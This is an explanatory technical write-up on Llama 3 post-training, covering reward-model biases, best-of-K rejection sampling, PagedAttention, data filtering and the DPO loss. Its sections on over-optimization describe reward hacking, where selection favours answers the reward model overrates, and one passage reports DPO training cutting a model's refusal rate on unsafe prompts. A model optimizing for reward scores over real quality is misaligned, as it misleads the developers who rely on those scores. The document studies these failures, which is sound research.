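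A reward model can inherit biases from its pre-trained base model before it is trained on any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and relationships, even after training on identical preference data. The gap between the two mostly closed with about 100,000 preference pairs or more. Meta also started its reward model from a pre-trained Llama checkpoint, but it probably had far more comparisons than that, which should have weakened this particular bias. However, a gap between Qwen, a Chinese model family, and the other two remained after 100,000 pairs, so more data may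 not remove every inherited bias.

None of these studies tested Meta's reward model, which may have had fewer of these faults or different ones. Fein and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor or penalize the writing styles of particular language models, but this would have had limited influence on rejection sampling, because the candidates usually came from one checkpoint and shared a style. Biases about length, formatting and expressions of confidence could have had much more effect on which answer Meta kept, because these can vary a lot between 20 samples from the same model.

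## Rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning

Once Meta had a new reward model, it ran rejection sampling on the annotators' prompts. It sampled *K* answers to each prompt, typically between 10 and 30, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

Most researchers call this best-of-*N* selection, where *N* is Meta's *K*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, compare it with another kind of rejection sampling, in which the developer draws one answer at a time and stops at the first whose score passes a threshold. Best-of-*K* generates a fixed number of answers per prompt, but it always returns one, even if they are all bad, which is one reason Meta also had to filter the results.

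### What more samples buy

The table shows the expected score of the best of *K* answers, assuming the scores of a model's answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution.

| Answers sampled (*K*) | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of outscoring one new answer | Divergence from the sampling model, in nats (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
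| 10 | 1.54 | 90.9% | 1.40 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 96.8% | 2.43 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99.0% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99.9% | 5.91 |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from 10 samples to 30 triples the compute and adds half a standard deviation, while going from 30 to 1,000 takes 33 times as much compute and adds 1.2. The Llama Team didn't explain how it chose *K*, but 10 to 30 looks sensible given these figures.

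If no scores tie, the highest-scoring of *K* answers outscores a new answer with probability *K*/(*K* + 1), because each of the *K* + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound, since ties lower the true figure. The reward model assigns the scores, so a 97% win rate doesn't mean that people would prefer the chosen answer 97% of the time.

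The last column shows how far selection moves the answers away from what the model normally writes. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(*y*) is the model's probability of writing answer *y*, and π_K(*y*) is the probability that *y* comes out of the selection, the divergence is

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_K}\left[\log \frac{\pi_K(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

To calculate it, let *u* be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For the best of *K* answers to fall below rank *u*, all *K* must fall below it, which happens with probability *u*^*K*. Selection therefore makes an answer at rank *u* more or less likely by a factor of *Ku*^(*K*−1). With *K* = 10, the very best answers become ten times as likely, and an average one becomes about fifty times less likely. Taking the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

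$$D = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For *K* = 10 it is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, which means a selected answer is typically about four times as likely as it was before selection. For *K* = 30 the factor is about eleven.

For years, researchers treated this formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two answers are the same. If a model has just two possible answers, each with probability one half, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the developer draws. Beirami and colleagues found that the formula similarly overestimates the divergence for "What is the capital of France?", since a model has few ways to answer it. Rejection sampling can change little on such prompts because it has far fewer distinct answers to choose from than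 when a user asks for a vacation plan for three plants.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

All of these gains are in the reward model's score, which is only a stand-in for quality. Selection favors good answers, but also ones the reward model overrates. Beyond some point, choosing from more candidates can raise the score while making the answers worse. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines it this way.

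Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start with a milder case. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent random noise, both with normal distributions. The share of a high score that reflects real quality is then

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the reward model's noise has the same variance as the answers' true quality, half of the apparent gain is real. The top-scoring answer of 10 is then about 1.1 standard deviations better than average in true quality, and the top-scoring answer of 30 about 1.4, compared with 1.5 and 2.0 under a perfect reward model. This kind of noise makes sampling less efficient, but a larger *K* still helps.

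In their experiments, however, true quality eventually fell. Human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected answers with those, and checked the results against the large one. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that the true reward followed

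$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α describes the initial benefit of selection and β the harm that builds up, so the reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then declines. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing.

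Their main explanation for the decline is that selection finds answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, selection may pick answers so long that the pattern no longer holds.

Rare mistakes also become more common as *K* grows. Suppose that one answer in a hundred contains some flaw that the reward model mistakes for brilliance. A single sample has a 1% chance of being such an answer. With 10 samples, the chance that at least one is among them, and therefore wins, is about 10%. With 30 it is 26%, and with 1,000 it is practically certain. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general bound that captures this trade-off. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constant factors, the selected answer falls short of a good alternative policy by at most

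$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{K} + \varepsilon\sqrt{K}$$

*C* is larger when the model rarely writes the kind of answer the alternative policy would give, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the model's own answers. As *K* grows, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, but the second term grows because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where accuracy with an openly available reward model rose and then fell as they drew more samples.

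The turning point can depend heavily on small differences between reward models. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose correct answers have the higher average score, μ_c against μ_w, but wrong answers have the wider spread, σ_w against σ_c. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

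$$K^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

For example, suppose the scores of correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong answers have a mean of 0. The crossover comes at about 3,000 samples if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, but at about 7 if it is 1.5. The formula is an approximation for large numbers of samples, so the 7 is imprecise, but it shows that drawing 10 to 30 samples isn't automatically safe. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still fail on the few answers with extreme scores.

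With more human comparisons, a developer can select more aggressively. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As in the earlier experiments, a larger reward model, here with 70 billion parameters, supplied the scores treated as true. The best achievable gain grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it did not level off. In their theoretical model, the gain is limited both by the divergence a developer allows and by the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so raising only one eventually stops helping.

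Researchers still disagree about whether best-of-*K* is a good method in principle. Huang and colleagues proposed an alternative that limits how strongly a high score can favor an unusual answer, and proved that its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of samples grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) objects that earlier analyses measured expected reward, whereas developers usually train and test reward models on pairwise comparisons. Sriraman and Block found that earlier proposals are themselves suboptimal when judged by win rate. Plain best-of-*K* can still suffer from reward hacking by this measure, so they proposed a variant that provably avoids it.

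It is hard to say how much this affected Meta without accuracy figures for its reward model. Meta's *K* was small compared with the thousands of samples in many of these experiments, and it probably had far more comparisons. But most of these studies consider selection as a way to answer a user directly, where a bad choice affects one conversation. Meta trained on the selected answers, so a flaw that the reward model consistently scored highly could recur across the trained model's answers.

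Retraining the reward model in each round should have helped. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit for reinforcement learning, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Under the same assumptions, their best-of-*K* formula becomes α*d* − β*d*²/*k* for *k* rounds, so splitting the same total distance over six rounds cuts the harmful term to a sixth. But new rounds don't remove the loss from ordinary noise, and the assumptions are optimistic, since any bias shared by all six reward models would persist.

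### System prompts in later rounds

Rejection sampling can only pick from what the model writes. If all 20 plans for looking after the plants during a vacation are long, cheerful essays, the reward model can't choose a short checklist. In later rounds, Meta therefore added system prompts that told the model what tone, style or format to use, with different instructions for different capabilities. If a system prompt asked for numbered steps and no introduction, for example, all 20 candidates would be checklists, and the reward model could choose the one with the best advice. This also reduces the effect of the reward model's biases about length and formatting, because the candidates differ less in both.

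The Llama Team didn't specify whether it removed these system prompts before fine-tuning. Removing them would teach the model to write in the desired style by default, while keeping them would mainly teach it to follow such instructions when it receives them. Removing them fits the stated purpose better, since Meta wanted the selected answers themselves to have a suitable style.

### Fitting more answers into memory

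Rejection sampling requires generating a lot of text. At the average answer length in Meta's comparison data, 20 answers to each of a million prompts would come to 5.7 billion tokens, and Meta would discard nearly all of them. To generate answers faster, the Llama Team adopted PagedAttention, a method that Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*.

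The system stores some intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time a language model writes a new token. Kwon and colleagues calculated that the cache for a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 800 kilobytes per token, or up to 1.6 gigabytes for one sequence of 2,048 tokens. Graphics processors are most efficient when they work on many answers at once, so their speed is limited by how many answers' caches fit in memory.

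Earlier systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each answer, large enough for the maximum length. Most answers are much shorter, and in the systems that Kwon and colleagues measured, only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held token data. PagedAttention uses a technique from operating systems to divide the cache into small blocks, of 16 tokens by default, which can sit anywhere in memory. The system assigns a new block only when the previous one is full, so an answer never wastes more than part of one block.

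Blocks also let several answers share the cache for their common prompt, which suits rejection sampling particularly well. In Meta's comparison data, the average answer was about 280 tokens long and followed about 760 tokens of prompt and earlier conversation. Storing 20 such candidates separately would take space for 20,800 tokens. Sharing the first 760 would cut that by 69%, to 6,360. Kwon and colleagues measured smaller savings, between 6% and 31%, when they sampled several answers to the same prompt.

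PagedAttention uses memory flexibly, but the length of an answer isn't known in advance, so memory can fill up partway through if many answers turn out long. PagedAttention can then move some of the cache to the computer's main memory and bring it back later, but this takes time. Meta avoided this by setting a maximum output length and starting a request only if there was enough room for an answer of that length. Memory is packed somewhat less tightly as a result, but the cache never has to be moved.

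The Llama Team reported that these measures together more than doubled the throughput of rejection sampling. Kwon and colleagues had found improvements of two to four times over earlier systems. The gain comes from processing more answers at once, since the attention calculation itself was 20% to 26% slower than in a highly optimized alternative. Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *vAttention*, later criticized PagedAttention for this kind of slowdown and for requiring developers to rewrite the attention code. Doubling throughput let Meta sample twice as many answers per prompt, or cover twice as many prompts, with the same amount of computing.

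### Training on the selected answers

In the SFT step, Meta trained the pre-trained model on these answers and the other examples in its data mix. For a prompt *x* and a target answer of *T* tokens, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

For each token of the answer, the model reads the prompt and the correct answer so far, then assigns a probability to the next token. An answer token with a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with a probability of 10% adds 2.30. Prompt tokens don't add to the loss.

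If training succeeds, the model's first attempt will be closer to what was previously the best of 20 attempts, as ranked by a reward model. But the loss treats every token of the target as correct. If the chosen vacation plan contains good advice for the fern and bad advice for the cactus, the model learns the bad advice along with the good.

Meta ran supervised fine-tuning on its largest models for 8,500 to 9,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The 405B's pre-training schedule had 1.2 million steps and a peak learning rate eight times as high. Meta didn't publish the batch size for fine-tuning, so we can't tell how many examples it used or how often it repeated each one.

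The final mix, excluding safety data, had the following composition.

| Subject | Share of examples | Turns per dialogue | Tokens of context | Tokens in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.7% | 6.3 | 657 | 317 |
| Code | 14.9% | 2.7 | 379 | 375 |
| Multilingual | 3.0% | 2.7 | 231 | 290 |
| Exam-like | 8.1% | 2.3 | 124 | 173 |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.2% | 3.1 | 360 | 302 |
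| Long context | 0.11% | 6.7 | 37,395 | 741 |
| All | 100% | 4.7 | 536 | 310 |

Context means every turn of the conversation before the final answer. The mix differs from that of the human comparisons, which were 82% general English. Code's share is about twice as large as it was there, and the share for reasoning and tools is more than three times as large. Meta depended less on annotators for these subjects because it could generate many synthetic examples, and a program can check the answers to many of them.

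Long-context examples make up only 0.11% of the examples in the mix, but each has around 38,000 tokens, so they supply about 5% of all the text. Nearly all of that text is context, and long-context examples supply only about 0.3% of the tokens in final answers.

### Cleaning the data

Models wrote most of this data, and their responses tend to repeat certain patterns. If an assistant apologizes too often, most of its 20 candidates may contain an apology, so using the reward model to choose among them does little to fix the problem. Meta first handled such patterns with rules, as it did for the emojis and exclamation points. To reduce apologies, it identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and adjusted how often they appeared in the dataset. Balancing makes more sense than deletion here, because an assistant should sometimes apologize, for instance when a user points out a real mistake.

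Meta then used models to label and score the examples. It fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a topic classifier, which assigned each example a broad category, such as mathematical reasoning, and a narrower one, such as geometry and trigonometry. With these labels, Meta could see what the dataset contained and adjust the proportion of each topic.

Meta then measured the quality of each example in two ways. It scored the examples with the reward model and counted the top quarter as high quality. It also prompted a Llama 3 checkpoint to grade each example. General English could receive up to three points, for accuracy, instruction following, and tone and presentation. Code could receive up to two, for having no bugs and for meeting the user's intention. On this scale, only examples with full marks counted as high quality.

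The two measures often gave different results, and Meta kept every example that passed either one. It explained that combining them gave the best recall on an internal test set. Recall is the share of the good examples that a filter keeps. If two filters keep different good examples, combining them this way keeps more than either would alone.

A made-up example shows the downside of this. Suppose 400 of 1,000 examples are good. The reward model selects 250 examples, of which 180 are good, and the Llama grader selects 350, of which 250 are good. Both select 110 of the good examples and 20 of the bad ones.

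| Rule | Examples kept | Good examples kept | Recall | Share of kept examples that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model approves | 250 | 180 | 45% | 72% |
| Llama grader approves | 350 | 250 | 63% | 71% |
| Either approves | 470 | 320 | 80% | 68% |
| Both approve | 130 | 110 | 28% | 85% |

Accepting either score lets in a slightly larger share of bad examples but keeps far more good ones. Requiring both loses almost three quarters of the good examples, and those losses might fall mostly on difficult prompts, where even good answers are less likely to get full marks. Meta had this problem with code, where a strict filter removed too many hard examples and lowered benchmark results.

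Another reason not to rely on the reward model alone is that its scores for different prompts aren't on a common scale, so the top quarter may contain too many examples from prompts that tend to get high scores. Examples from other prompts can still be kept if Llama grades them highly. But the Llama grades don't protect against over-optimization. An answer that won rejection sampling because the reward model overrated it may pass the quality filter for the same reason, even if Llama grades it poorly. Only the stricter rule would have caught such answers. The Llama Team reported recall but not how many bad examples got through.

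Meta also wanted to prioritize harder examples, and measured difficulty in two ways. The first, called Instag, had Llama 3 70B list the separate intentions in a prompt, with more intentions meaning greater complexity. A request for a vacation plant-care plan that covers three plants, allows for a single visit from a neighbor and fits on a sticky note has more intentions than a question about a wilting basil plant. This count can miss short but hard prompts, such as a one-line request for a difficult proof. Meta also had Llama 3 rate the difficulty of whole dialogues on a three-point scale, which could catch some of these.

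The last step removed near-duplicates. Meta used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to group complete dialogues by meaning. Within each group, it ranked the dialogues by their quality score multiplied by their difficulty score. It then went through them from highest to lowest, keeping only those that were not too similar to any it had already kept. Meta measured this with cosine similarity, which compares the lists of numbers that represent two texts and is close to 1 when their meanings nearly match.

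Here is how this could work for five dialogues about houseplants, with invented scores and a similarity threshold of 0.90.

| Dialogue | Quality × difficulty | Highest similarity to a kept dialogue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Vacation plan for three plants, with one visit from a neighbor | 3 × 3 = 9 | None kept yet | Keep |
| B: Vacation plan for three plants | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.94 (A) | Remove |
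| C: Vacation plan for one fern | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.84 (A) | Keep |
| D: Wilting basil | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.60 (C) | Keep |
| E: Drooping basil | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.96 (D) | Remove |

Suppose C has a similarity of 0.93 to B. The filter still keeps C, because it has already removed B by the time it reaches C. If it had started with B, it would have removed both A and C. Sorting matters because it puts the dialogue with the highest combined score first, so when several are nearly the same, the filter keeps that one and removes the others. The procedure is called greedy because it makes each decision in turn and never changes an earlier one.

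One drawback of multiplying the scores is that a poor answer to a hard prompt (1 × 3) gets the same score as an excellent answer to an easy one (3 × 1). The Llama Team didn't report its similarity threshold, how it combined the two measures of quality and the two of difficulty into one product, or how much data this step removed.

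## Direct preference optimization as Llama 3 used it

Meta's last training step in each round was DPO. The loss it used looks much like the reward model's loss because Rafailov and colleagues derived it by rewriting the problem that PPO tries to solve to remove the separate reward model.

### From the reward to the loss

The problem is to find a policy π that earns high rewards without straying far from the reference model. For a prompt *x*, this means

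$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The number β sets the price of drifting away. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers, so both terms are averages over the same answers and fit into one expression. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, as Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, shows line by line:

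$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability, scaled up for answers with high rewards. These scaled values don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total,

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

fixes that. The expression is then the KL divergence between π and the rescaled distribution, minus log *Z*(*x*), which doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

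$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. If the separate watering plans earn a reward 2 points higher than the advice to soak every plant, the optimal policy with β = 1 multiplies the reference model's odds of the first answer over the second by *e*², or about 7. With β = 0.1, the value Meta used, it multiplies them by *e*²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

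This formula can't be used directly, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer. But it can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so β log *Z*(*x*) is the same for both and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues proved that dropping this term loses no generality in principle, because rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

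The last step is to put the model in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown optimal policy and make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For a chosen answer *y*_c and a rejected answer *y*_r, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]$$

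This is the reward model's loss with each score replaced by β times a log-ratio. Computing the scaled margin *m* takes only four numbers per pair: the log-probability of each answer under the policy and under the reference model.

### What each update does

Let *g*_c and *g*_r be the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and the rejected answer. Each points in the direction that makes its answer more likely. The gradient of the loss is then

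$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, (g_c - g_r)$$

Training moves against the gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ(−*m*) scales this push. It is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and drops to 0.12 when the margin reaches 2. If the margin goes the wrong way, to −2, the factor rises to 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

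The margin measures improvement over the reference model, not whether the policy prefers the chosen answer. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability 30 lower than the rejected one, and training narrows the gap to 10. The margin is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the push has already weakened to 0.12, although the policy still strongly favors the rejected answer. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. They tested three reference models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and even one that had already had preference training favored the rejected answer in about 45% of the pairs.

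Meta set β to 0.1, a common choice, and the learning rate to 10⁻⁵, which is high for DPO. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used 7 × 10⁻⁷ for a 70B model, about a fourteenth of Meta's rate, and Yuan and colleagues tried nothing above 10⁻⁶. But larger batches usually allow a higher rate, and Meta didn't publish its batch size or the number of DPO steps, so we can't tell from the learning rate how much DPO changed the model.

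It is also unclear how Meta handled prompts with a third, edited answer. Meta may have used the version of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues derived for rankings of several answers, or it may have split each ranking into pairs.

### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Suppose that during training the log-probability of the chosen answer, the separate watering plans, falls by 5 and that of the rejected soaking advice falls by 25. The scaled margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 25) = 2, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the chosen answer is now about 150 times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 5 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 15.

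This happens in practice, in models as small as the 410-million-parameter Pythia that *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) examines and as large as the 70B model that Pang and colleagues trained. It may seem odd, given that the gradient contains an explicit push to make the chosen answer more likely. The reason is that both answers depend on the same parameters, so a push on one also moves the other. With *g*_c and *g*_r again standing for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step of plain gradient descent changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

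$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c) \propto \|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r) \propto g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2$$

The dot product is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. If ‖*g*_c‖² = 5, ‖*g*_r‖² = 35 and the dot product is 10, the changes are −5 for the chosen answer and −25 for the rejected one, as in the example. The chosen answer falls because pushing the rejected answer down also lowers the chosen one by 10, which is more than the 5 it gains from its own gradient.

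The rejected answer often has the larger gradient. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces this to the logarithm in the loss, which magnifies reductions in probability. Lowering a probability from 0.2 to 0.1 changes its logarithm by 0.69, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 changes it by only 0.41.

*MaPPO* (2025) reviews another explanation, which suggests that some decline is unavoidable. The log-ratio, averaged over answers sampled from the reference model, equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. If the policy changes at all, the average log-probability of those answers must fall. The chosen answers don't all have to become less likely, since the whole decline could occur in the rejected ones. But if earlier fine-tuning has already made the chosen answers typical of the reference model, their probabilities have little room to rise.

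A drop of 5 is also small per token. Spread evenly over an answer of 284 tokens, the average in Meta's comparison data, it would lower each token's probability by less than 2%. In practice the decline is uneven. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and found that the log-probabilities of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, while the largest drop for a single token in an answer was typically about 10. They think DPO can improve a model's writing while making the chosen answers less likely because a few outlying tokens account for much of the drop.

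Whether the drop does harm depends on which answers gain the lost probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop likelihood displacement and consider it benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good. They showed that the probability can also go to answers with the opposite meaning. In one experiment, they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell by as much as 0.84, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability.

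Their second experiment was closer to ordinary post-training. They took the 8B assistant from the April release, had it answer each unsafe prompt twice, and used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of another. The model's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the researchers were training it only to refuse.

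Razin and colleagues traced the problem to pairs whose chosen and rejected answers the model represents similarly. They measured this similarity with a score called CHES, which sums the model's internal representations for each answer, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. The score has the same form as the gradient formula above, with the sign reversed. In their tests, the pairs with the highest scores produced the largest drops in the chosen answers' likelihood, while on pairs with low scores the chosen answers became more likely.

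Meta discarded pairs when annotators rated the two answers as nearly equal, which may have removed some of the risky pairs. But similar answers can still differ in quality. An annotator could rate a polite refusal "significantly better" than a preachy one, and the pair would pass Meta's filter even though both answers refuse.

Recent data probably helped too. When a rejected answer is already very unlikely, lowering its probability further can shift probability from nearly every other answer to the one the model already favors most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that this "squeezing effect" is weaker with on-policy pairs, because their rejected answers are ones the model might actually write.

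### Masking the formatting tokens

Meta made two changes to the standard DPO loss. The first was to mask out the special tokens that structure a conversation, in both chosen and rejected answers. These are header tokens, which show each message's source and destination, and termination tokens, which show when one side has finished. The model still read these tokens, but their probabilities no longer counted towards the margin.

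Meta saw models trained without the mask repeat the ends of their answers or stop abruptly. It hypothesized that this happened because the loss pushes the likelihood of tokens common to both answers up and down at the same time.

The formula shows where such a conflict can arise. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and each token's probability depends on the text before it. A header directly after the prompt follows the same text in both answers, so its two terms are equal and cancel. A termination token follows different text in each, so its terms need not cancel. DPO therefore trains the model to stop after the separate watering plans and not to stop after the soaking advice, although both answers are complete. Depending on which of these generalizes, the model may break off other answers too early, or continue past their end and repeat itself. This would account for both faults,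 but Meta published no measurements of them.

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) took masking further in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, removing about 50 of the most common tokens from the loss, including "the", commas and line breaks. A reward model agreed with the human labels in HH-RLHF 61.4% of the time when they cut these tokens from the answers, but only 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance, when they kept only these tokens. Training with the mask raised a 7B Qwen model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of general instruction following, from 49.7% to 52.8%.

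But removing everything the two answers share seems to go too far. *TD-DPO* (2026) reports such an experiment on a model for conversations about autism support. A main benchmark score fell from 92.3 to 87.9, and the answers became longer and more repetitive. Meta had introduced its much narrower mask partly to prevent repetition. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes a milder version that masks only the opening tokens both answers share, but those tokens cancel out in the plain DPO loss anyway.

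### Adding a likelihood term

Meta's second change was to add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term with a weight of 0.2, which is the SFT loss applied to the chosen answer in each pair. Meta said the term helped keep the format of the answers intact and stopped the chosen answers from becoming less likely. The first reason suggests that the term still covered the formatting tokens that Meta had masked out of the DPO loss, although Meta doesn't say so.

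The effect depends heavily on whether the NLL term sums or averages the token losses in an answer, which the Llama Team did not specify. The table compares the two for an answer of 284 tokens.

| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | DPO loss | Change in total loss, NLL summed | Change in total loss, NLL averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 | −15 | 0.13 | −1.57 | −0.57 |
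| −5 | −25 | 0.13 | +0.43 | −0.56 |

With a summed term, the fall of 5 in the original example adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the loss. This outweighs the 0.57 reduction in the DPO loss, so the total loss is higher than if the model had not changed. With an averaged term, the same fall adds only 0.0035, and the two ways of reaching a margin of 2 give almost the same loss.

Meta described its term as similar to that of Pang and colleagues, who divided by the length of the answer, so Meta probably averaged too. If so, the term was weak compared with DPO at the start of training. DPO initially pushes up the log-probability of each chosen token with a strength of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while the averaged term adds 0.2/284, or 0.0007. But the DPO push fades as the margin grows, and the two are equal at a margin of about 5. A small, steady push may also be enough to determine whether the chosen answer becomes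 more or less likely when DPO's upward push on it and the spillover from the rejected answer nearly cancel.

Pang and colleagues, a group from Meta and New York University, provided the best evidence for the NLL term. They had the 70B Llama 2-Chat model write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't to get 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs with β = 0.1 and, after trying four weights for the NLL term, chose 1. They repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

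| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Llama 2-Chat | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

The fourth row is the closest to Meta's situation, since Meta also ran SFT before DPO. The NLL term was still needed when training started from an SFT model. On GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely, especially after SFT, while adding the term made them more likely. SFT alone made both the right and wrong solutions more likely. Three more iterations with fresh pairs raised the GSM8K score to 81.6%.

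Pang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks that each have a single correct answer, and all but a few of the solutions came from the model itself. They said it was unclear whether the term would be needed for pairs from other models, or how well the method would work on general instructions. Meta's data differed in both respects, since it was mostly general English and it paired answers from different models.

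Meta also cited Pal and colleagues (2024), who showed mathematically and in experiments that DPO often lowers the likelihood of chosen answers. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the policy makes the chosen answer less likely than the reference model does. They were most concerned about pairs that differ in only a few words. This could matter for Meta's edited answers, which may share most of their text with the originals. But when Razin and colleagues tested this idea on UltraFeedback, the number of edits separating two answers didn't predict which pairs would cause a drop, whereas CHES did.

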